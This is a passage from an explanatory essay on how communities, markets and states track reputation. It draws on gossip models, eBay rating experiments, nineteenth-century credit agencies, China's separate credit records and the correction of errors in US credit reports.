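Under some norms, cooperation can last even when people judge each other privately. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that it could be stable without any judge under Simple Standing, which differs from Stern Judging only in approving of help to a bad person. According to Lab Manager, Plotkin's group has since shown that people can also sustain cooperation by looking at several of a person's actions and forgiving some bad ones, a method they call "look twice, forgive once". The Shasta County ranchers did something similar when they kept tallies of favours and put up with small losses.

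Gossip can also bring people to agree. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models people who judge each other privately and then gossip for several rounds. In each round, everyone picks a person at random and adopts that person's opinion of, say, Carl, then does the same for every other member of the population. This copying gradually makes their opinions alike.

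A small increase in agreement can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose help is worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up, people misjudge 2 percent of acts, and they fail to give 2 percent of the help they intend. Cooperation in a population of 100 then needs about 12 rounds of gossip after each round of observation, according to the formula in Kawakatsu and colleagues' paper. That much gossip reduces disagreement by only 11 percent. If help is worth twice what the helper gives up, cooperation needs 34 rounds. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) reached the same threshold from a more general model.

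The number of rounds grows in proportion to the population, from 12 for 100 people to about 118 for 1,000. Each person also has ten times as many others to discuss, so everyone would have to take in about 118,000 opinions between observations, compared with about 1,200. Gilson (2024), in *Psst — Wanna Know Why Gossip Has Evolved in Every Human Society?*, reports that a few hundred Americans whose conversations researchers recorded spent an average of 52 minutes a day talking about people who were absent. That might be enough time for 100 people but hardly enough for 1,000. Real gossip is more selective than the model assumes, since people mostly discuss those who matter to them, but that also leaves many people whom hardly anyone discusses.

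Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, also concluded that cooperation needs a lot of gossip. In their simulations, people could ostracise cheats as well as talk about them. Dividing the population into groups reduced the harm from errors in passing on gossip.

A common source can produce the same agreement with far less talk. Kawakatsu and colleagues proved that gossip among peers has the same effect as occasionally consulting one person whose opinions everyone can adopt. In the example with 12 rounds, people would need to take about a third of their opinions from that source, however large the population was, and could form the rest themselves. A shared record can therefore support cooperation without replacing private judgement, provided that help benefits the recipient much more than it burdens the helper.

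More gossip is needed when people make mistakes in passing it on, but bias can reduce the amount needed. In this model, gossip that tends to flatter people helps cooperation. Under Stern Judging, a strong enough tendency to speak badly of people can help too, because it also makes opinions alike. But in the simulation by Testori and colleagues, malicious gossip reduced cooperation among agents that met at random, so slander may not help outside this model.

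People can also avoid the damage that disagreement does by judging a donor from the donor's own point of view. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, called this empathy. An empathetic Ben who saw Ann help Carl would approve of her if she thought well of Carl, whatever Ben's own opinion of him. In simulations of 100 people, cooperation rose from almost none to almost complete as empathetic judgement became more common. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' example, judging this way about one time in nine would be enough. However, Ben has to know what Ann thinks, and she can take advantage of him by pretending to think badly of anyone she would rather not help.

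These routes work best in groups whose members talk to each other, so a central judge adds less to a society of such groups. Suppose people help each other in 95 percent of dealings within their own group but only 50 percent of dealings with other groups. A judge whom every group follows could raise the overall rate from 86 to 95 percent if a fifth of all dealings cross group lines, and from 59 to 95 percent if four-fifths do. Kessinger and Plotkin add that dealings between groups may be more valuable, which would increase the gain.

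Clancy (2021), in *The Merits of Social Credit Rating in China?*, suggests how someone might defend China's plans to score citizens. He reasons that people can track only about 150 relationships, so cooperation among strangers needs institutions, which China lacks because most of its people long lived in small farming communities. That limit applies to one person, though, and a group can be larger if its members pass on news. Clancy's premises also support courts, consumer protection and professional licensing, none of which requires a score for every citizen.

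### Selling postcards to strangers

Online markets provide the best evidence on whether records help strangers trade. A website can tally ratings and show them to millions of people at almost no cost, while word of mouth takes time and loses information with each telling. Most studies of eBay have found that sellers with better ratings sell more or get higher prices. But these sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and have better goods, so the ratings may not be the cause.

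Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, dealt with this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author of the study, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score of more than 2,000 with only one negative rating. He made up 200 matched pairs of lots and opened seven new accounts with no ratings. He sold one lot from each pair under his usual name and the other under a new one, assigning them at random. He gave all buyers the same service and varied the look of the listings so that nobody would notice the experiment.

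The established name sold 63 percent of its lots and the new names 56 percent. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established name 8.1 percent more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to almost 19 percent.

Some of the premium may have come from interpersonal reputation rather than the public score. Buyers who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24 percent of the bidders on his established account's lots and 11 percent on the new accounts' lots, counting a bidder once for each lot. Resnick and colleagues concede that these customers' own experience of him could explain some or all of the premium.

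The experiment also measured the value of a good record on a site where everyone has a record, not the value of having records at all. The new names sold more than half their lots, perhaps because buyers knew that a newcomer who cheated would soon get bad ratings. A laboratory experiment by Bolton and colleagues, described by Resnick and colleagues, comes closer to testing the value of having records. Buyers decided whether to send money, and sellers then decided whether to ship the goods. Both behaved better when they could see strangers' past behaviour, but not as well as people who dealt with the same partner repeatedly.

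Buyers also have a reason to pay newcomers less. A seller with bad ratings can open a new account, so if buyers trusted new accounts fully, bad ratings would do him little harm. Paying newcomers less helps deter dishonest sellers, but honest newcomers earn less too. *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate* cites an eBay study in which sellers with poor ratings were more likely to be driven out of the market, so ratings seem to have some effect despite this loophole.

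A follow-up to the postcard experiment found, more puzzlingly, no clear penalty for negative ratings. The researchers gave three of Swanson's new accounts one or two negative ratings each, complaining that the goods were worse than described. They then used 35 more pairs of lots to compare those accounts with new ones that had only positive ratings. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the others 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample, and there was no price penalty either.

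Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers never clicked through to the individual ratings. At the time, eBay showed only the net score beside each listing, which one or two negatives hardly changed. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings as well, and a later study found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

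## What a score measures and what it leaves out

Any summary short enough for strangers to use, such as eBay's net score, leaves something out, and the people who compile it cannot know which details a particular reader will need.

### Knowledge that stays local

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning of the economy. He said that the knowledge a planner would need never exists in one place, because it is scattered among people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. A board of experts can collect scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, but not knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers will sail half empty. Hayek counted knowledge of people as the second kind.

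He argued that statistics cannot convey such knowledge, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for a particular decision. In a register of missed payments, for example, a man who gambled away his wages looks the same as a man who stayed home to nurse his wife. Their neighbours know the difference, and a shopkeeper deciding whether to give them credit would want to know it.

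Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", but he saw that this man also needs information from elsewhere, which prices supply. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Prices differ from official scores in two ways, though a defender of scoring might point out that both are single numbers that leave almost everything out. People form prices by buying and selling, so anyone who knows something that others don't can act on it and move the price. A neighbour who knows that an official score is wrong can't change it in this way. Users of tin also all need to know how scarce it has become, whereas a lender, an employer and a prospective father-in-law need to know different things about the same man.

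### Why officials simplify

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how rulers once knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. To tax and conscript people, officials had to make society "legible", meaning uniform enough to record and monitor from the centre. They replaced local customs with standard ones, such as permanent surnames, common weights and measures, and land registers.

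In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott describes a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road, because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names are useful locally, but four other nearby towns also have a "Durham Road", so a bleeding driver who gave that name to an ambulance dispatcher might wait a long time. On state maps the road is Route 77, which doesn't indicate where it goes but lets any stranger find it.

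Local reputation has the same strengths and weaknesses as the local name. "Watch out for Tom" is useful to a neighbour who knows the speaker and remembers what Tom did, but of little use to a lender in another city. The lender needs something more like a route number and will give up some detail to get it. In a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Bradford DeLong pointed out another drawback of leaving things local, that a state that cannot read society cannot restrain bandits or local bigwigs. Frank Ellis's neighbours in Shasta County, for instance, needed an elected official to make him build a fence.

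In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott compares official simplifications to abridged maps, because they represent only the part of society that interests the official. When the state acts on such a map, people change their behaviour to suit it. A French tax that lasted until 1917 was based on the number of doors and windows in a house, a quick way to estimate its size. Peasants responded by building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century.

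The harm from what a measure leaves out can take a long time to appear. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began to measure forests by the timber they could sell, and then replanted them with straight rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. Yields were good for nearly a century, then fell steeply because the new forests lacked the undergrowth, insects and animals that had kept the soil fertile. A few good years are therefore weak evidence that a simple measure has captured what matters.

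Scott adds that large firms simplify at least as drastically as states, though only where this is profitable. Moving a register from a ministry to a company may change who profits from it, but the company will have its own reasons to ignore local detail.

### One general score or many ratings

In *Give us a little social credit*, Devereaux and Peng (2020) applied Hayek's argument to ratings of people, which they distinguish by how much of a person each covers. Single-aspect ratings cover one feature, such as how well a professor teaches. Multi-aspect ratings cover several features separately, as on many dating apps. Single-scale ratings reduce a whole person to one number. Peeple, an app for rating people that appeared in 2016, used a single scale, and users and the press condemned it almost unanimously.

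In Devereaux and Peng's model, a rating is a weighted average. The scorer marks each person on several characteristics, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results. A specialised rating can put most of the weight on whatever matters for one kind of dealing, while a general social credit score uses the same weights for everyone in every kind of dealing.

Suppose Mina scores 95 out of 100 for repaying debts and 65 for driving, while Tom scores 65 for repaying debts and 95 for driving. A general score with equal weights gives both of them 80. Suppose also that the repayment score is the percentage chance that the person will repay a loan. A bank that lends 100 and receives 120 if the borrower repays can expect to gain 14 from Mina and lose 22 on Tom. If the bank has only the general score and reads it as the chance of repayment, it expects to lose 4 on each of them and refuses both.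 If it raises the repayment to 130, it expects to gain 4 on each and lends to both, but it will lose 15.5 on average on Tom. With the repayment scores, it would have lent to Mina and refused Tom in both cases.

A general score will therefore wrongly mark some people as untrustworthy and others as trustworthy. Devereaux and Peng argue that when many scorers compete, people whom one system rates badly can move to another, and someone may invent a better rating for people who don't fit the usual pattern. A single central scorer has less reason to improve, and the data it learns from always describe the past.

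Devereaux and Peng base this on a model and did not test it on real ratings. They assume that data have become cheap enough to support many scorers and that people can switch between them easily. They also concede that ratings become more useful as more people use them, which favours a few large scorers. The United States had more than 1,400 consumer credit bureaus in 1940, but mergers later left three dominant firms, so someone with a bad file at all three has no other major bureau to switch to.

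In models of the donation game, cooperation depends on people agreeing about who is in good standing. But these models contain only one kind of conduct, so they don't support a general score over separate ones. Lenders can agree about borrowers, and passengers about drivers, without anyone combining the two judgements.

### From local opinion to ledger

The mercantile agencies of nineteenth-century America sold local opinion to strangers. Wholesalers in New York sold goods on credit to country storekeepers they hardly knew, and relied on letters of recommendation that were easy to get. Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant who had failed in the financial panic of 1837, set up the Mercantile Agency in 1841 to offer a better source of information. It had 133 subscribers by that August, according to Bunk's *Rate the Room*, an excerpt from a book by Bruce Carruthers.

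Tappan's correspondents, mostly lawyers, wrote to his agency in New York about the storekeepers in their districts. They received no pay, but in return they got the chance to collect debts there. Clerks copied their reports into large ledgers. When a subscriber asked about a storekeeper, a clerk read out the entry from behind a screen, and the subscriber could take notes but got no copy. The agency had about 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s.

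Storekeepers with a good name at home could now order goods from a distant city without carrying letters or even making the journey. Wholesalers got a warning about bad customers, and Tappan let them test the service free. He invited merchants to bring a list of their bad debts since 1841 and see how the debtors had stood in his books at the time of the sale. This could show whether the agency had missed bad customers, but not whether it had warned against good ones, so an agency that gave everyone a bad report would have passed.

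The early reports kept much of the local detail. In 1850 a correspondent described Charles Dull, a Philadelphia paper dealer, as a man with a poor personal reputation who would still pay any note he signed. Oliver Hutchins, a New York shoe dealer, failed several times, but his reports remained sympathetic because he tried to repay his creditors. A lender could learn more from these entries than from a grade, although they were hard to compare and not always right. Alfred Herrenschmidt, a leather dealer with a rich father, received a glowing report in 1852, but two years later he was out of business and had reportedly fled to Strasbourg.

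Even a detailed report usually replaced many local opinions with one. A reporter remarked in 1883 that most country towns had two business factions, and that members of one always complained when the correspondent belonged to the other. People in the town could listen to both sides, but a wholesaler in New York might hear only the correspondent's. Merchants who did not share the agencies' ideas about disclosure had another difficulty, because an outsider could easily assume that a reticent merchant had something to hide. Olegario (1999) studied immigrant Jewish merchants, whose traditions clashed with the growing demand that businessmen open their affairs to outsiders.

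Subscribers also wanted answers without a trip to the agency's office. John Bradstreet, Tappan's main rival, sent out sheets on which numbers stood for phrases such as "economical" or "good moral character". Subscribers could turn the numbers back into words, so the code lost none of the phrases. More detail was lost when the agencies began to print overall grades. Bradstreet did so in 1857 for some 17,000 names, and Tappan's old firm, by then under Robert Dun, followed two years later.

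From 1864 Dun's reference book gave each business one mark for its capital and another for its general credit, which was supposed to reflect character and ability. Dun told his New York office to keep the credit mark close to the capital mark, so an honest storekeeper with little money would have had trouble earning a high grade, however well his neighbours thought of him. In 1837 Francis Grund, an Austrian-born journalist, had praised Americans for lending according to a man's honesty and industry as much as his property. Dun's grades gave property more weight, probably because money was easier to put into a number.

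The entries could also be old. In 1900 an association of credit managers found that nearly 60 percent of the reports it surveyed from Dun and Bradstreet either lacked a financial statement or were more than a year old. The agencies still grew enormously, and Dun's book listed a million names by 1886. A neighbour's knowledge of a business was usually better than its grade, but most subscribers knew no neighbour they could ask.

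### China's separate records

China has no single national social credit score for each citizen, although foreign reports often described one covering debts, manners and politics. The business adviser MS Advisory finds only local pilots for individuals in 2026. *China's social credit score*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the system as fragmented, little digitalised and concerned mainly with businesses. In 2020 a commission that advises the US Congress had already called the word "system" misleading. It found that the government gathered the data centrally, but that the policies were a disjointed mix of national rules, industry rules and city experiments (USCC 2020).

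Four kinds of record are easy to confuse:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial credit records | The central bank and licensed credit firms | Loans and repayments |
| Public credit information | Government agencies, which share it on a national platform | Compliance with official rules, such as those on tax |
| List of judgment defaulters | The courts | People and firms that have not obeyed a court judgment |
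| Platform ratings | Private firms | Conduct on the firm's own service |

People in China confuse the records too. In an August 2026 column for Caixin, *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* ("Can 'Credit China' cure every credit problem?"), Liu Xinhai criticised a video by the well-known economist Li Daokui for treating the four kinds of record as one, as if anyone with a "credit problem" could look it up and fix it on the official Credit China website. Liu warned that people who do not know which record is causing their trouble may go to the wrong office. Since April 2026, according to the law firm CMS, companies have had new national rules for getting negative public records removed.

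The court list has the harshest consequences for individuals, including the public shaming of defaulters in some places. Beijing Review reported in 2025 that people on it face restrictions on travel, employment and financial services, and that their number fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade. The headline of another column by Liu, from January 2026, put the number at 8.48 million. People are put on the list for failing to comply with a court judgment, but the legal scholar Frank Pasquale wrote in Boston Review (2018) that millions of people with low scores could not travel, and Devereaux and Peng also wrote that low scores put people on the court's blacklist.

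Devereaux and Peng believed that Chinese officials intended to build a single comprehensive score, but MERICS notes that the main blueprints did not mention scoring individuals on a large scale. This weakens Devereaux and Peng's use of China as an example, though their argument still applies wherever someone introduces a general score.

Part of the confusion came from Sesame Credit, a score from 350 to 950 points that an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched in the 2010s. Its published weights were 35 percent for credit history, 25 percent for purchases, 20 percent for income and assets, 15 percent for personal information and 5 percent for social behaviour on the platform. Alarmed reports focused on social behaviour, which had the smallest weight. Sesame was one of eight commercial trials, and in 2018 the central bank licensed a single joint firm, Baihang, in which all eight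 companies held shares. The weights therefore applied to one company's early product and are not evidence of how the Chinese state judges people in 2026.

Some local governments have tried scoring or rewarding conduct more broadly. International Intrigue's *China’s new social credit rules just dropped* lists a 2017 Shanghai scheme that covered dog owners' offences, a 2019 Beijing scheme that covered bad manners on public transport, and 2022 plans in Liaoning province to reward blood donors. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a scheme that the authorities held up as a model. The scheme monitored and rewarded government employees more intensely than ordinary citizens. Urban residents and government staff had more chances to earn rewards, while rural residents faced more penalties. A villager could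 have a lower score than a city clerk without being less trustworthy, because the score partly measured where people lived and who employed them.

The national system may still change. International Intrigue reports that the latest rules are meant to make it more unified. The government published a draft social credit law in November 2022, but CMS had seen no further news of the draft when it reviewed the rules for 2026.

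### Points and motives

Some critics would object to a general score even if it were accurate. Jelena Dzankic argues in *The Docile Minds of Perfect Societies* that points encourage "instrumental conformity" instead of virtue, because people learn to do whatever earns points. She imagines a city with a fixed list of rewarded and penalised deeds. Jack sees an old woman having a heart attack across the street. Helping her earns nothing and jaywalking to reach her loses points, so he would keep a perfect score by walking on. Jill is a taxi driver who is rude to her passengers, but the points she earns by giving blood make up for the ones she loses.

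Pasquale has a related worry about rewarding "filial piety", the devotion of children to their parents. In his Boston Review essay he asks how much shorter a son's visit may be if his father nags, and whether one of three children owes less time than an only child. Someone has to settle such questions to award the points, and Pasquale fears that affection will suffer once people start counting visits. He uses the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that tyranny occurs when one kind of good, such as money, dominates areas where it does not belong, as when a billionaire buys an election.

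One reply is that people also behave well for fear of gossip. The Shasta County ranchers kept mental accounts of favours, and people in Simpson and colleagues' experiment gave more when they merely expected others to rate their morality. Anyone who values good deeds only when the motive is pure has as much reason to condemn village life as a points scheme. Dzankic grants that people have always judged one another. Her examples are imaginary, so they cannot show how often points displace better motives.

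In these examples, the two systems treat circumstances differently. A neighbour who saw Jack run across the road would know why he did it and would probably think better of him. Jill's passengers would not excuse her rudeness on the grounds that she gives blood, since her donations do nothing for them. Under the points scheme, whoever wrote the list has decided how many donations make up for an insult, and the passengers have no say.

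Gossip can also leave out the circumstances, and someone three streets away may hear only that Jack ran out into the traffic, but she can ask what happened. The designers of the list could add an exception for emergencies, but they would then have to anticipate the next case.

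## How errors arise and how they are corrected

A landlord can make a mistake by turning away a good tenant or by letting a flat to someone who wrecks it. A good tenant whom one landlord misjudges can try the next, but if all of them misjudge her at once, she has nowhere to rent. How often they all make the same mistake depends on where they get their opinions.

### Twenty landlords and a thousand tenants

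Suppose a town has 20 landlords and 1,000 people looking for a home, 50 of whom will stop paying or damage the property. The landlords share a register and refuse anyone it flags. It flags 90 percent of the bad tenants and only 4 percent of the good ones, so all 20 landlords refuse 45 bad tenants and 38 good ones.

The register classifies 957 of the 1,000 people correctly, but 38 of the 83 it flags, or 46 percent, are false positives, people wrongly marked as untrustworthy. Good tenants far outnumber bad ones, so a small error rate among the good produces almost as many names as a high detection rate among the bad. If the town had only 10 bad tenants, the same register would flag 9 of them and about 40 good ones, so four names in five would be wrong. Every landlord consults the same list, so none of the 38 can rent anywhere in town.

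Now suppose that there is no register and each landlord judges every applicant separately, with the same accuracy. The first landlords that good tenants approach turn away about 38 of them, the next ones turn away one or two of those, and after that almost all the good tenants have a home. The chance that all 20 landlords refuse the same good tenant is 0.04 to the twentieth power, which is practically zero. But a bad tenant has a 10 percent chance of being accepted by each landlord. The probability that all 20 refuse him is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or 12 percent, so if he keeps trying he finds a home 88 percent of the time. He will need about nine applications on average, and that inconvenience may be his only penalty.

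Real landlords talk to each other. Suppose each one has a probability *q* of copying the verdict of the last landlord the tenant approached, and otherwise judges afresh. The chance that all 20 refuse a good tenant is 0.04 × (*q* + 0.04 × (1 − *q*))¹⁹. For a bad tenant, 0.9 replaces 0.04 in both places.

| How the landlords decide | Good tenants whom all 20 refuse (of 950) | Bad tenants whom all 20 refuse (of 50) |
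|---|---|---|
| Each judges separately | 0 | 6 |
| Each copies the last landlord half the time | 0 | 17 |
| Each copies nine times in ten | 6 | 37 |
| Each always copies | 38 | 45 |
| All use the register | 38 | 45 |

Some copying is useful. When landlords copy half the time, they keep out almost three times as many bad tenants as when they never copy, and still house all the good ones. Even when they copy nine times in ten, only 6 good tenants fail to find housing, because a tenant with an undeserved bad name needs to meet just one landlord who judges him independently. If no landlord ever does, the town ends up with the same errors as it would under a register.

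The register's one advantage for the tenant is that she can ask what is on it and demand a correction. When landlords repeat what they have heard, she has no office to appeal to and may never learn that there is a story about her.

The example favours separate judgement by assuming that the landlords' mistakes are unrelated. If all 20 distrust people with a certain accent, they will all refuse the same good tenants, even without speaking to each other. Schneier's small-town lenders, who favoured their own circle, made this kind of error. A register can contain the same prejudice, but an outsider can at least count the people it flags.

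### Errors in gossip

People copy one another's judgements even when they can see the facts for themselves. In a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues, 14 groups of nine students decided whether to give money to one another and wrote comments on how others had behaved. Players sometimes saw both a person's actual decisions and a comment on them. The comment gave them no new information, yet it changed how they treated the person. Most comments were fair, in that cooperative players received kinder ones. But an unfair comment would also have influenced players who had seen the decisions themselves.

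In a 2008 experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues, players read several comments about the same person. With more comments, players were better at directing help to those who had been helpful, and a false comment had little influence as long as it was in the minority. This works when each commenter saw something first-hand. If five landlords repeat one landlord's story, a sixth who counts them as five witnesses will become more confident without being better informed.

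Asking for a second opinion is a natural way to check a doubtful story, but it may not correct bias when a lot of money depends on reputation. Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, had 234 students in Budapest play a prisoner's dilemma and send one another happy, neutral or sad faces about other players. Each player also gained or lost money according to how their average trust score compared with those of five rivals. Messages about rivals were more negative than other messages. In some sessions, a player who received a message could ask for another about the same person. This removed the bias against rivals when little money depended on the scores, but the bias returned when ten times as much did.

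Players who could check often received two messages that disagreed. They also sent less praise about people they trusted. Their trust scores averaged 37.5 out of 100, compared with 47.9 in sessions with no special way to check a message, and they cooperated 30.9 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent. The statistical analysis doesn't clearly show that checking lowered cooperation. With only a face to send, players couldn't explain why two witnesses disagreed, as people can in conversation. In every version, players who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation, so the scores were a fair guide to conduct despite the slanted messages.

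Published ratings can make an early error grow, because each rater sees the earlier ratings. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in 2013 on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They gave one fake vote each to a few thousand comments, chosen at random from about 101,000 new ones. A fake up-vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the comment's final rating by 25 percent on average. A fake down-vote did no lasting harm to the rating, because enough later readers voted the comment up to cancel it.

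That is encouraging for anyone with an undeserved bad mark, but these readers had the comment in front of them and risked nothing by disagreeing. A landlord who hears that a tenant wrecked a flat can't inspect it, and he risks his own property if he rents to her anyway, so he is much less likely to correct a mistaken report.

### Errors in official records

Errors in files usually have more ordinary causes, such as a clerk's slip or a confusion between two people. In 1976 Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that grew out of the old mercantile agencies, told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a contractor in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old high-school student whom the agency paid to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's petition for the company's. Greenmoss's president learned of the report from his bank. The agency sent the five subscribers a correction about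 a week later but would not tell him who they were, so he could not explain the mistake to them himself.

Automatic matching produces the same confusion on a larger scale. TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, used to add an alert to a credit report if the person's first and last names matched a name on the government's list of terrorists and drug traffickers, without comparing dates of birth. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to a Californian named Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered an injury they could sue over.

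The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the best-known measurement of credit report errors in 2013. The researchers had people check their reports from the three large bureaus and encouraged them to dispute any mistakes. One in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five got a bureau to correct something. According to *Reporting on credit reports* (2013), slightly more than one in ten saw their score change afterwards, and about one in 20 saw a change of more than 25 points. The FTC concluded that 5 percent of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for things like car loans and insurance.

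Most of the errors were therefore harmless to the person concerned. But the bureaus had files on about 200 million Americans, so 5 percent was about ten million people. The method mainly finds errors that hurt the person, since few people dispute a report that leaves out a payment they missed. A correction doesn't prove there was an error, because a bureau must also delete accurate entries that it cannot verify.

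Newer figures are higher but less reliable. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their credit reports in 2021, and 34 percent found at least one mistake. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44 percent did, and 27 percent found a mistake that could lower their score. People who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody checked whether the mistakes they reported were real. Some mistakes were as minor as an old address.

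Complaint counts are even harder to interpret. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance in the United States, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. These figures cover all complaints, not only those about credit reports. The CFPB blamed the rise on social media influencers and on credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed. If the CFPB is right, the rise mainly reflects how easy it has become to complain. The figures would look much the same if the credit bureaus had become careless, so a regulator needs to check a sample of files to tell which explanation is right.

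### Clearing one's name among neighbours

In a small community, someone who has behaved badly can apologise, as the rude rancher in Shasta County did. An apology is little use to someone who has been falsely accused. She needs the people who spread the story to take it back, and the correction has to reach everyone who heard the story.

Many people go on half believing a false story even after hearing it corrected. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had students read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that someone had carelessly stored cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. The students remembered the correction, but many still relied on the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They relied on these much less when the reports offered another cause, such as evidence of arson. The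 same probably holds for people's reputations, so "Anna didn't wreck the flat" is likely to do less good than "a pipe burst while Anna was away".

The tenant can find a second source herself. She can ask a former landlord to speak for her or bring a friend whom the new landlord trusts, and in the 20-landlord town she needs to convince only one person. Finding a source is harder for a newcomer or for someone whose only previous landlord started the story.

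She can also move somewhere nobody has heard of her. This works whether or not the story is true, which is one reason gossip restrains people poorly when they can leave easily. But she leaves behind her friends and perhaps her job, and like a new seller on eBay, she has to accept worse terms until people know her. Neither the guilty nor the innocent can escape a national register this way.

Finally, she can sue for defamation, a false statement to a third person that damages someone's name. It is libel if it is in writing or another lasting form, and slander if it is spoken. Truth is a defence, and so, broadly, is having given an opinion rather than stated a fact. This makes "I wouldn't have her back" much safer to say than "She broke the boiler." In England, a claimant must usually sue within a year, and since 2014 has also had to show that the statement caused serious harm or is likely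 to.

In common-law countries, a landlord who honestly answers another landlord's enquiry about a tenant normally has "qualified privilege". A tenant who sues for defamation therefore loses unless she can show malice, even if she can prove the statement false. The rule protects honest references, which landlords would otherwise be afraid to give. English courts have, however, allowed negligence claims over careless references. In 1994 the House of Lords let an insurance salesman named Spring sue his former employer for negligence over a reference that called him a man of little or no integrity. The employer had believed the reference but had not taken enough care to check it.

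A jury awarded Greenmoss Builders $350,000 against Dun & Bradstreet, mostly in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court let the award stand in 1985. Greenmoss had a written statement, a single defendant able to pay, and losses large enough to interest a lawyer. Victims of gossip rarely have any of these. The tenant in a town where landlords copy one another can't tell who spoke first, and a lawsuit would repeat the accusation to people who had not yet heard it.

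### Disputing a record

US law largely protects credit bureaus from defamation suits unless they act with malice. In return, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their files and dispute what is in them, and it requires bureaus to remove most negative entries after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. A bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must delete anything it cannot verify. If it keeps the entry, the person can add a short statement to the file.

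CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* tells people who find an error to contact both the credit bureau and the company that supplied the information, because the company may otherwise send the same mistake again. Consumer advocates complain that a bureau's investigation often consists of asking the supplier whether its own data are right. The CFPB reported in 2022 that the three large bureaus had given relief in fewer than 2 percent of the complaints they were required to review in 2021, down from about 25 percent in 2019. The bureaus replied that credit repair firms had sent in many of the complaints.

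Correcting errors depends as much on people seeing their entries as on the quality of the investigation. In the FTC's study, about four out of five people who found a potentially important error got a correction. If all 38 good tenants on the town's register saw their entries and had the same success, about 8 would remain on it. If only a third looked, about 28 would remain. Requiring landlords to tell people which register led to a refusal would therefore help more than a better-staffed desk that few people know about.

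The desk also has to deal with the other 45 people on the list, who have just as much reason to complain. If it deletes whatever it cannot verify within 30 days, it will let some bad tenants off, especially when complaints flood in. If it demands more proof, it will turn away some good tenants who have none. The CFPB has also begun to require more of people who complain. Gerstner's *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints* (2026) reports that filing a complaint with the agency has taken more steps since the summer of 2026. Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026) reports that the agency said in August it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints because they were one-sided. The accounts are one-sided, but they also let outsiders notice when hundreds of people describe the same mistake.

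Expiry removes entries after a set time whether they were right or wrong, so nobody has to review them or prove an error. It helps people with wrong entries only slowly, and the wait depends on when the period starts. In the United States, the seven years run from the missed payments. China's central bank keeps overdue records for five years after the borrower settles the debt, a central bank official told Yicai, a financial news outlet, in June 2026. A borrower who never pays therefore eventually gets a clean report in the United States but not in China.

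The official also said that people can dispute an error in their Chinese credit report for free and will receive a written answer within 20 days. That is quicker than the American rule, but it helps only people who understand the report well enough to notice the mistake. Liu Xinhai argued in a July 2026 column for Caixin that this has become the main weakness of Chinese credit reporting, now that the database is built.

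### Credit repair in China

China has gone further than most countries in writing rules for getting off its public lists. The national Credit Repair Measures, which took effect on 1 April 2026, cover the negative records that government agencies publish on the Credit China website. They divide these records into three grades:

| Grade | Typical cause | Earliest removal on request | Automatic removal |
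|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warning or small fine | As soon as the offender has met its obligations | 3 months at most, and usually no publication at all |
| General | Larger fine or confiscation | 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious | Very large fine, lost licence, or entry on a list of seriously untrustworthy parties | 1 year | 3 years |

If an offender hasn't put things right when the maximum period ends, what happens next depends on the rules of the agency in charge of that field. The site does not normally publish records about individuals, so the measures mostly concern companies.

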